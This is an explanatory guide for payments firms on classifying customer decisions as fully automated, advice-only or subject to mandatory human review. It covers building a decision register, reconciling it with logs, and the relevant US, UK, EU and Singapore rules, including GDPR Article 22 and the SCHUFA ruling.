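# Classifying payments decisions about customers as automated, advisory or subject to human review

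## Payments decisions and the three classes

Banks and payment firms decide who may open an account, how much a customer may borrow, which payments go through and which refund claims succeed. Software makes some of these decisions alone. In others, a person decides after seeing a score or warning from software, and for some outcomes the law or the firm's own policy requires a person to consider the case first. To classify its decisions, a firm lists them and determines which of these arrangements applies to each. The classification matters legally because data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, for example, gives customers particular protections against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

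The classification covers customer-impacting decisions, which change an identifiable customer's or applicant's access to money, credit, an account or a payment. A declined card counts, however small the purchase, but a forecast of next quarter's fraud losses does not, because it changes nothing for any particular person. Most of the difficulty lies with adverse outcomes, which are refusals, blocks, freezes, lower limits and closures.

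### Models, rules, alerts and decisions

A model is a program that estimates something from data and usually returns a number, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. A fixed rule is a condition and a consequence that someone wrote in advance, such as declining a payment if it exceeds the available balance. An alert is a request for a member of staff to look at a case. The decision is the point at which the outcome takes effect, such as when a payment stops or an account opens.

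Two firms might use the same fraud model and get the same score for a transfer, 87 out of 100. At the first firm, any score above 80 raises an alert, and an analyst reads the case and either blocks the transfer or lets it go. At the second, any score above 80 blocks the transfer immediately, without a person deciding. An inventory of models therefore cannot show which decisions a firm has automated, so somebody has to trace what happens after the model produces a score.

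The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar line. Its *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* describes profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person and can be part of an automated decision. But the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, as the law firm Wiggin notes, uses "decision" broadly to cover conclusions as well as outcomes, so the legal boundary may not fall exactly where a firm's engineers would put it.

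### One customer's path through a firm

A hypothetical customer, Ana, applies to a payments firm for an account with a card and a small credit line. The first decision comes before she finishes the form. A fixed rule rejects applicants who are under 18 or live outside the country, and Ana passes.

The firm next checks Ana's identity as part of know your customer (KYC), the work of establishing who a customer is and learning enough about them to judge the risk of serving them. Software compares her passport photograph with a picture she has just taken and returns a match score, and the decision is whether to accept or reject her identity. The firm also runs sanctions screening, which compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and organisations that the firm may not deal with. A possible match raises an alert, but it may only be a shared name. If the firm delays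 Ana's application while someone checks the alert, that delay is itself an outcome for her.

A credit model then estimates how likely Ana is to fall behind on repayments, and a rule turns the estimate into the decision, a limit of £1,500. How often firms use AI for this is uncertain. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the use of AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy overall, though some firms use it to pre-screen applicants, score applications and set prices. Many of the techniques are well established, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction.

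Once the account is open, Ana buys groceries with her card. The shop's terminal sends the payment request to the firm, and the firm's software approves or declines it within moments, too quickly for an analyst to read the case.

Some months later Ana sends £4,000 to a payee she has never paid before. A fraud model gives the transfer a high score, a rule holds the money, and an alert goes to an analyst. The hold, which takes effect at once and without a person, is one decision, and the analyst's later choice to release or block the payment is another. If Ana is paying a deposit on a flat that afternoon, the hold may matter more than the analyst's choice, though staff tend to think of the analyst's choice as the real decision.

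The analyst releases the payment, and the payee turns out to be a fraudster, so Ana asks for her money back. The decision is whether to pay her claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it. Software may propose an answer based on the details of the claim.

Finally, the firm's anti-money-laundering (AML) controls, which are meant to detect, prevent and report attempts to disguise the proceeds of crime, flag a run of unusual deposits into her account. The firm freezes the account, investigates and closes it. The freeze, like the hold, is a separate decision, and its effect depends on the customer. For example, someone with a second account elsewhere can still buy food. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance uses an automated account freeze as its example of a decision that affects some people significantly and others hardly at all.

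### The three classes

A decision is *fully automated* when software determines the outcome and no person considers the case before it takes effect. The card decline at the grocery till is an example. People wrote the rule and set the threshold for payments in general, but none of them looked at Ana's payment.

A decision is *recommendation-only* when software gives a score, flag or proposal and a person with authority to depart from it decides. The analyst's decision to release or block Ana's held transfer is one example. The person must be able to use that authority in practice. If the analyst could only confirm the block, or needed a manager's permission to release the money and never got it, the software would in effect have made the decision.

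*Mandatory human review* applies when a law or the firm's policy forbids the outcome from taking effect until a person has considered the case. For example, a firm might adopt a policy that no account closes on suspicion of fraud until an investigator has read the file. The investigator will usually see a score too, so the decision can also fit the description of recommendation-only. The difference is that a firm can stop sending held transfers to analysts whenever it likes, if nothing forbids it, but it cannot drop the investigator without breaking a law or changing its policy. When both descriptions fit, it is sensible to record the decision as mandatory human review, so that the record shows a person is required.

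These working definitions do not determine a decision's legal status, and the legal tests differ by jurisdiction. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* treats a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement, so a decision may still count as solely automated if a person only glances at the case.

One product can fall into all three classes. For example, a lender might use a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000. Applicants above 700 get the loan automatically. Those between 600 and 700 fall in the review band, where an underwriter decides with the score as advice. Below 600, the software proposes a refusal, which the lender's policy requires a person to review before the applicant is told. Because only some of these decisions are automated, the lender needs a separate entry for each outcome.

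### Actual class and required class

Each decision also needs two classifications. The actual class describes how the firm makes the decision in practice. The required class is the least strict class that law and policy allow. If either requires a person's involvement, the required class is mandatory human review; otherwise, it is fully automated. Recommendation-only can therefore appear only as an actual class, for decisions where the firm uses a person's judgement without being obliged to.

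A firm determines the required class of a decision from statutes, regulators' rules and its own policies, and the actual class from system settings, case records and how reviewers spend their time. A firm that records only one class will be tempted to take it from the policy document, and its register of decisions will then match its policy even when practice differs.

The invented lender might find this when it checks:

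| Outcome | What happens in practice | Actual class | Required class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, score above 700 | Software approves at once | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Borderline case, 600 to 700 | An underwriter decides, with the score as advice | Recommendation-only | Fully automated |
| Refusal, score below 600, office hours | A reviewer reads the file before the refusal goes out | Mandatory human review | Mandatory human review |
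| Refusal, score below 600, overnight | The review queue times out after four hours and the refusal goes out | Fully automated | Mandatory human review |

The exercise exists to find cases like the last row. Nobody at the lender chose to automate refusals. An engineer set a time limit so that applicants would not wait too long, and refusals after six in the evening stopped getting the review promised in the policy. This would not show up in the lender's model inventory, its policy or an interview with the daytime reviewers.

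The borderline row shows the opposite mismatch, because an underwriter decides cases that, at this lender, neither law nor policy requires a person to review. This breaks no rule, and the lender may find the underwriter's judgement worth paying for, but it takes staff time and makes customers wait. Where a firm's practice falls short of the required class, the firm has to restore the review. It can relax the requirement instead only if the requirement came from its own policy and the law does not also impose it.

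Evidence that organisations misjudge their own practice comes mainly from outside payments. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The legal publisher Chambers reports that the regulator found many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The sample was small, and sifting job applications differs from investigating a blocked transfer, but the same error could occur wherever a person's role in a decision is less important than it looks on paper. The ICO's (2026) impact assessment for its draft guidance, which covers all sectors, also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

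### Review on request

Many firms let a customer challenge an outcome and have a person look at it again. This review on request begins only if the customer asks, after the outcome has taken effect.

A customer's right to ask for human review does not change the class of the original decision. If software refuses Ana's refund claim and a complaints handler reverses the refusal three weeks later, the refusal was still fully automated, and Ana went three weeks without the money. If another customer made the same claim and never complained, no person considered it. A firm that counts its complaints team as human review will therefore overstate how many of its decisions people make. The right to ask still matters to customers, and the law sometimes requires it, so the firm should record it separately from the decision's class.

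### What the Bank of England and FCA survey measured

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives a rough baseline for the United Kingdom. The central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, surveyed firms, and 118 responded. They reported that 55% of their AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making and that 2% made decisions fully autonomously.

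The report describes "24% of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions on its own while people oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Read literally, "those" are the 55%, so semi-autonomous use cases make up about 13% of the total (0.24 × 0.55). The report's chart casts some doubt on this reading because its caption refers to percentages of firms. When the Bank of England discussed the survey again in 2025, it repeated the 55% and the 2% as shares of use cases but left out the 24%. The literal reading is still the better one, but the 13% is calculated from a single sentence.

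These figures count AI use cases, not decisions. A fraud model counts as one use case whether it scores a hundred payments a day or a million. Many use cases don't involve customers, and operations and IT formed the largest business area, with about 22% of the total. The survey also leaves out decisions made by fixed rules. Its definition of AI is broad, but firms are unlikely to have listed the rule that declines a card when the balance is too low. In payments, such rules make a great many fully automated decisions, so the 2% is a poor measure of how often software alone decides a customer's case. The survey's categories also don't match the three classes. A semi-autonomous system that settles clear cases and passes doubtful ones to staff would need at least two entries in a firm's register.

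Payments firms made up a small share of the survey's 118 respondents. Fifty of the respondents were UK banks, and the survey grouped payments firms with exchanges and credit reference agencies.

The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) while the survey was open, so firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 responding firms, 105 completed the full survey, which asked in detail about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Among those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed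 human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, and one firm can appear under several headings, so the 2% in 2026 does not show that the 2024 figure of 2% is unchanged.

No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Of the agent results, this figure is the most relevant to customers' cases, but it excludes the older models and rules that already decline cards and hold transfers.

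Both editions also show that firms buy much of this software from other companies. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models. DIGIT reports that by 2026, third-party systems made up 53% of the systems firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. A firm that buys its fraud screening may have to ask the supplier whether a high score raises an alert or blocks the payment before it can fill in the actual class.

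## Building a register of decisions

A decision register lists the firm's decisions that affect customers, with the actual and required class of each. A firm that starts the list from its software will miss decisions, and US banking guidance illustrates why. It is safer to start from what customers receive and work back to the decisions behind it.

### Working back from outcomes

The firm first lists every outcome a customer can receive. Templates for letters, emails and app messages are a good source, since most refusals and closures produce a message. For card payments, staff list the decline codes the firm's systems return to shops, such as the code for insufficient funds. Some outcomes produce no message, so staff also need the status fields in the account system, such as "frozen" or "limit reduced". Staff also read complaints, because customers complain about things nobody at the firm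 thought of as decisions, such as an application that stayed pending for three weeks.

Staff then sample recent cases for each outcome and trace each one back through the logs to the point where the outcome became fixed, meaning the last moment when a person or program could have changed it before it took effect.

Suppose a customer claims a refund and receives a refusal letter signed by a claims handler. According to the log, software proposed a refusal on Monday at 09:11 and put the claim in the handler's queue, where nobody opened it. On Thursday at 17:00 a scheduled job closed every claim that had waited three days and applied the proposed answer. On Friday another program produced the letter and added the handler's name. The outcome was fixed on Thursday at 17:00 without anyone considering the claim, although anyone reading the letter would assume that the handler had considered it.

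Next, staff record everything before that point that could have changed the result, including fixed rules, models, outside suppliers and people. For each person, they note what information the person had and what the person had authority to do. They then enter the decision's actual class, which these facts determine, and its required class. Finally, they compare the register's monthly totals with the number of outcomes customers received. If customers received more refusals than the entries account for, a decision is missing from the register.

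A sample shows the usual route well but can miss a rare one. If 2% of refusals follow an unusual route, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing none of them. Staff should also search the whole log for refusals that don't fit the routes they have found.

### Why a list of models misses decisions

Many banks already keep a list of their models and may want to build the register from it. On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance.

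The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no such theory behind its design or use. An inventory that follows this definition would therefore omit some fixed rules that refuse customers, such as rejecting applicants under 18 or declining a card when the balance is too low. Other rules are harder to classify. If an analyst chooses a £2,000 limit on transfers to new payees after a statistical study of fraud losses, a bank could argue that a theory underpins the rule or that none does.

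SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. An agent that reads refund claims and refuses some of them could therefore be missing from the model inventory too. The regulators still expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to determine what controls such tools need.

Even models within scope may get little attention if they matter more to customers than to the bank. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. They judge a model's materiality by its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by portfolio size, for example. A model that closes forty accounts a month might well be immaterial to a large bank, however serious each closure is for the customer. The bank may need to do little more with immaterial models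 than identify them, monitor their performance and check whether they have become material.

In their brief guidance on inventories, the regulators say it is common practice to keep a comprehensive set of information on models in use or under development. They say an effective inventory has enough information for a bank to understand the risks of its models individually and together. The passage doesn't list required fields or cover whether a person decides the customer's case.

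The same principles apply to models bought from suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code, data or method secret. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, monitoring its results, and documenting any changes made to fit the bank's needs. For a fraud model, the register also has to show whether the supplier's product only returns a score or declines the payment itself. A bank could follow all these practices and still not know this.

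SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act on violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets.

Model inventories may become shorter. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the definition appears intended to reduce the number of systems covered, and the consultancy KPMG describes the exclusions as "allowing for aggressive inventory de-scoping". A bank that does this will remove rules and agents from its inventory while they continue to refuse customers. The gap may narrow again. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July,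 CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### What other rules ask firms to list

British guidance covers more rules but fewer firms. *SS1/23* (2023), issued by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and certain PRA-supervised investment firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It does not apply to electronic money firms or to small banks without such approval.

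Firms within the scope of SS1/23 must keep a comprehensive model inventory. *Implementing Model Risk Management Principles (SS1/23)*, a guide by the consultancy Katalysys, says the inventory should record each model's purpose and use, owner, status, assumptions, limitations, validation findings and links to other models. The trade association UK Finance notes that the expectations also cover models in suppliers' products, including fraud prevention software.

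The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) differs most from the US regulators on fixed rules. The PRA believes advances in technology are making decision-based rules vastly more complex and more statistical. *Model risk management*, a guide by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, explains that the PRA expects firms to assess rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions, even if they are not models. Firms may add these rules to their model inventories. A large bank might therefore list an elaborate set of fraud rules in London and leave the same rules out in New York. The simple balance rule would probably be left out in both.

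On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk management guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. The guidelines are not yet in effect. Institutions should meet sections 3 and 4 from October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). They are also accountable for AI that a third party develops or runs in the services they deliver, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

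MAS's consultation draft proposed an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all AI usage. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, objected that a full record for every use case, model, system and third-party feature could be an immense burden. It wanted full records only for higher-risk uses and asked whether several AI agents running on one system would each need an entry. ASIFMA's members would bear the cost, so they have an interest in a shorter list, but their question about agents is fair.

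Decisions are easier to classify in a register of decisions than in an inventory of AI. Each entry covers a decision rather than a system, so two agents that refuse the same kind of claim in the same way share one entry, while an agent that can both refuse claims and freeze accounts has two. The register also leaves out internal uses, such as summarising research, which make up much of the burden of keeping an AI inventory. However, it must include decisions made by fixed rules, which an AI inventory may omit.

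The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses yet another unit, the processing activity. Article 30 requires firms to record the purposes of their processing, the categories of people and personal data involved, the recipients of the data and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, firms must also record how long they keep the data and how they protect it. These requirements apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they cover a fixed rule that uses a customer's data. But one activity, such as "assessing credit applications", may contain a dozen decisions, and Article 30 does not require firms to record whether a person makes them.

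These lists are still useful for checking a finished register. Every model in the inventory that affects customers should appear in at least one entry, and so should every supplier listed in the Article 30 record as receiving applicants' data for a decision.

### What each entry contains

The example in the table comes from an invented lender that buys a fraud check from a supplier and runs it before its own credit model. The lender's procedure requires a person to review every refusal.

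| Field | What the firm records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The outcome as the customer experiences it | Refusal of a credit line after the supplier's fraud check |
| Trigger | The event that starts the process | Applicant submits the online form |
| Possible outcomes | Every result at this point | Refuse, or pass to the credit model |
| Customers affected | The groups that the entry covers | Consumers applying online in the UK |
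| Volume | Cases in a stated period | 5,200 refusals in November 2026 |
| Software used | Rules, models and suppliers upstream | Supplier's fraud model, with a rule that refuses scores above 90 |
| Who can change the outcome, and when | People with access and authority | Nobody before the refusal; the lending team can reopen the case afterwards |
| What happens if nobody acts | The default result | The refusal goes out within a minute |
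| Actual class | The class in practice | Fully automated |
| Required class and source | The class that law or policy demands | Mandatory human review, under section 4.2 of the lending procedure; legal team to confirm by 15 January 2027 whether the law also requires it |
| Review on request | Whether and how customers can ask for it | Yes, by phone or in the app; 85 requests in November, 20 refusals reversed |
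| Owner | The post responsible for the entry | Head of lending operations |
| Evidence | What the classes rest on | November decision log, 30 traced cases, supplier's written account of its settings |
| Date | When someone last checked the entry | 4 December 2026 |

The most revealing field is usually the one that records what happens if nobody acts. If human review is mandatory, a case that nobody reads stays undecided. If the refusal goes out anyway, the review is optional in practice, even if the procedure requires it. An undecided case can also harm the customer, so a hold needs its own entry.

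The entry for "Who can change the outcome, and when" needs a time as well as a name. At the fictional lender, the lending team has full authority to reverse a refusal, but only after the applicant has received it. If the entry gave only the team's name, the refusal would look like a human decision.

The source of the required class matters because the lender can change its own procedure but not the law. The example entry is complete even though the legal team has not finished its work, because the procedure alone makes human review mandatory. The lender should not relax the procedure until it has the legal team's answer.

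The owner should be someone who can change how the decision works and who will update the entry when the software or staffing changes. A compliance officer who can only ask the lending team for information is a poor choice. The evidence field should let a colleague repeat the check without interviewing the person who did it.

### How finely to divide decisions

A firm should split an entry in the register only when different outcomes, customer groups or routes fall into different classes. A single entry called "credit decisions" is too broad to be useful, but a register with an entry for every combination of decline code, country and product soon goes out of date.

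The level of human review often differs by outcome because firms treat refusals more cautiously than approvals. It can also differ by customer group, either because of the law, as when a firm serves both the EU and the United States, or because of policy, as when a firm sends a specialist every case involving a customer it has marked as vulnerable. Differences between application routes are less noticeable. An application made in a branch may reach an underwriter while an identical one made in the app does not.

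A firm may use sixty decline codes for card payments, all of which take effect without a person's involvement. These need only one entry, with the codes attached, if the required class is also the same for all of them. An entry needs to be split by amount only if the amount changes who decides.

If staff are unsure whether an entry covers one decision or two, they can check whether the answer to "who can change the outcome, and when" applies to every case in the entry. If they have to say "usually", the entry probably covers two decisions. For example, "usually an underwriter, before the letter goes out" suggests that an underwriter cannot change some decisions before the letter goes out, and those decisions need their own entry.

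### Reconciling the register with the logs

The invented lender refused 12,000 applications for credit lines in November. Under its procedure, a person reviews every refusal, so its first draft of the register has a single entry for refusals, with mandatory human review as both the actual and the required class. But its case system log lists a reviewer for only 2,400 refusals and none for the other 9,600 (80%).

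A refusal with no reviewer's name may still have been reviewed in another system, so the lender traces the step at which each of the 9,600 refusals became final. Reviewers handled 1,100 of them in an older case tool that does not send names to the main log. The supplier's fraud check refused 5,200 before the applications reached the review queue. Another 2,300 timed out after four hours in the queue, and an overnight job refused 700 when it applied a new affordability rule to pending applications. Staff cannot explain the remaining 300.

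| How the refusal became fixed | Refusals | Actual class |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer named in the main log | 2,400 | Mandatory human review |
| Reviewer found in the older case tool | 1,100 | Mandatory human review |
| Supplier's fraud check | 5,200 | Fully automated |
| Timeout in the review queue | 2,300 | Fully automated |
| Overnight job | 700 | Fully automated |
| No explanation found | 300 | Unknown; fully automated until evidence shows otherwise |
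| Total | 12,000 | |

A person reviewed at most 3,500 refusals, or about 29%. That is more than the 20% in the main log but far below the 100% in the procedure. Software alone made at least 8,200 refusals, or about 68%. The 3,500 is an upper limit because a name in a log shows only that someone handled the case. Measures of reviewer behaviour are needed to establish whether they considered it.

The lender replaces its single entry with four, one each for reviewed refusals, the supplier's check, the timeout and the overnight job. The 300 unexplained refusals stay on a list of open questions, with an owner and a deadline. They are only 2.5% of the total, but they may all come from one unknown route, which may produce more refusals over time.

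The lender's own credit model never scored the 5,200 applications that the supplier refused. If the lender had built its register from the model's records, it would have started with 6,800 refusals instead of 12,000 and could have reconciled all of them without noticing that 5,200 were missing.

### Decisions that are easy to miss

A supplier's refusals are easy to miss because the firm's systems may record them only as applications that went no further. To find them, the firm can compare the number of cases it sent to the supplier, which often appears on the invoice, with the number that came back for a decision. Some card payment decisions are also easy to miss, because the card network can approve or decline payments on a bank's behalf, under settings agreed in advance, when the bank's systems are unreachable. If the network declines a payment, the customer sees an ordinary decline, even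 though the bank's fraud model never scored the payment.

Timeouts rarely appear in a policy, but they leave a pattern in the data. If 2,300 refusals each happened exactly four hours after the application entered a queue, a person almost certainly did not make them. Refusals at three in the morning, when no reviewer is on shift, are also suspect.

Cuts to credit limits often happen in batches. An overnight job might lower the limits of 3,000 customers whose risk scores have worsened, and because none of them applied for anything, there is no case file. A customer may first learn of the cut when a shop declines the card. Staff who trace only the decline will find a correct rule about available credit and miss the earlier job that lowered the limit. A search for every scheduled job that can write to a limit or account status field will find most such decisions.

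Queue rules that close cases by default are harder to recognise as decisions, because the customer appears to have caused the outcome. For example, a firm asks a customer for proof of income and closes the account if nothing arrives within 14 days. Staff may say the customer failed to respond, but the customer may have sent the document to the wrong address, or sent it on time to a queue that nobody opened until day 15. The decision belongs in the register as fully automated because software closed the account without a person considering the case.

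## When the law treats a decision as automated

A decision is easy to classify when nobody looked at the case before the outcome took effect, and harder when the log lists a reviewer. In the EU and the UK, data protection law treats such a decision as automated unless the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. California applies a similar test from 1 January 2027, and a Colorado law that starts on the same day also covers decisions that people make with the help of software. A decision's legal status determines the firm's duties to the customer and, in some cases, whether the firm may automate the decision.

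### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for the article to apply: the case involves a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it has one of those effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

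Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the customer doesn't invoke it. A firm may not make such a decision by software alone unless one of three exceptions applies. The first is that the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. The second is that EU or national law authorises it, and the preamble says such a law could cover monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The third is that the customer has given explicit consent, which is hard to rely on if the customer can't get the product without agreeing.

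A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which the court said include the same three rights. A firm may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

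If an exception applies, the GDPR allows the firm to record the required class as fully automated, with review on request where the customer has a right to it. If none applies, a person has to decide before the outcome takes effect, so the required class is mandatory human review.

Firms must also tell customers that they make automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a CJEU ruling of February 2025, C-203/22, that requires a firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must put that claim to the regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

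The GDPR does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a clerk approves every refusal the software proposes, Article 22 therefore still applies to those refusals.

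### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to predict whether the person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

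OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the lending decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

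The CJEU held that producing the score was a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The score easily met the second condition because software produced it by profiling. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied for a loan and the score was too low, the bank refused in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

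The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal could count as an automated decision. SCHUFA could then tell OQ that it had made no such decision and owed her no explanation of one. The bank might owe her an explanation but would generally be unable to give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs an exception of its own. The CJEU did not decide whether German law provides one. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it does, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its production.

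The finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low described their behaviour. The CJEU did not make it a threshold, or set any other percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. The court also did not examine how carefully the bank's staff read each file. If a loan officer reviewed a file carefully, the bank's refusal might therefore count as a human decision, while the agency's score would still count as an automated decision as long as low scores nearly always led to refusal.

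### Whether SCHUFA reaches a bank's own model

Many lenders calculate scores themselves, and the judgment does not settle whether such a score can also be a decision. Much of the court's reasoning would still apply. A low score harms the applicant just as much whichever company calculates it, and the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on who owns the model. The court also said that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks of profiling, including discrimination, and those risks also arise when a lender does its own scoring.

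But the argument about the missing explanation does not apply when the bank runs its own model. The CJEU tied that argument to a situation with three parties, in which the applicant deals with the bank but the agency holds the explanation. A bank that runs its own model produces both the score and the refusal, and it has the information the applicant wants. The applicant can challenge the refusal itself under Article 22, so there is no gap in legal protection.

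A wide reading would also make the word "solely" nearly redundant. If every influential in-house score were an automated decision, a bank whose excellent underwriters had full authority could still fall under Article 22 because they usually agreed with the model. The narrower reading therefore seems to fit the judgment better, though a later court could disagree.

The choice between the readings often makes no practical difference. If a clerk's review is a token one that merely confirms the model's recommendation, the refusal is solely automated on either reading. The results differ when a competent reviewer reads every file and still agrees with the recommendation almost every time. The bank can then protect itself by confirming that an exception applies and offering the safeguards anyway.

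The Wiesbaden court asked about a score that one controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) sends to another. A supplier's fraud score resembles SCHUFA's if the supplier pools data from many banks for its own purposes. If the supplier only runs the bank's model on the bank's instructions, the arrangement is closer to an in-house one. The contract will usually show which applies, so it belongs with the evidence in the register.

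### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The amendment would replace the customer's right with a statement of when a firm may decide by software alone. It would also let firms use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. On a strict reading of the current exception, automation is never "necessary" for a loan contract, because a bank could always hire someone to read the applications.

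The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, apparently removed the Article 22 amendment from its first compromise text. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 17 April the Council had restored the amendment in a milder form. Its note to national delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the new text kept the prohibition and its three exceptions and put the point about contracts in the preamble. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) recorded no further change to this part by 11 June.

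The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate, followed on 22 June. According to its preamble, a firm may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a person could also make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm should choose the less intrusive one.

On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That may take a while, because members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament is expected to agree its position in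 February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

For now the existing Article 22 applies. A firm that wants to follow the amendment should use the October text, numbered 14756/26, because the June draft predates the agreement. Under the wording in the Commission's proposal or the June draft, the contract exception would become easier to use, so the required class of some decisions could change from mandatory human review to fully automated. The meaning of "solely automated" and the actual classes would stay the same.

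### The United Kingdom's new articles

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A firm in the UK may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. It must give the customer information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

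The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out two remaining restrictions. A firm may base an automated decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent or under certain conditions involving a contract or law and a substantial public interest. It also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest" for an automated decision. That ground lets organisations use data for pre-approved public purposes without weighing the effect on the individual. Outside these restrictions, the required class under UK data protection law is usually fully automated, with review on request. The firm's own policy or another law, such as the rules on credit, may require more.

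The ICO's document is a draft dated 31 March 2026, so a firm should check for a final version before copying its wording into a policy. It is still the most detailed official account of how the ICO expects to apply the new articles.

#### What counts as meaningful involvement

UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO lists five marks of meaningful involvement, and the list is not exhaustive. The person should:

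- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The fraud analyst might have full authority to release held transfers and still not review them properly. If the analyst's screen shows only the score and a button to confirm, the analyst can't take the relevant facts into account. An analyst with all the facts but no training might not know that the model often wrongly flags house deposits as fraud.

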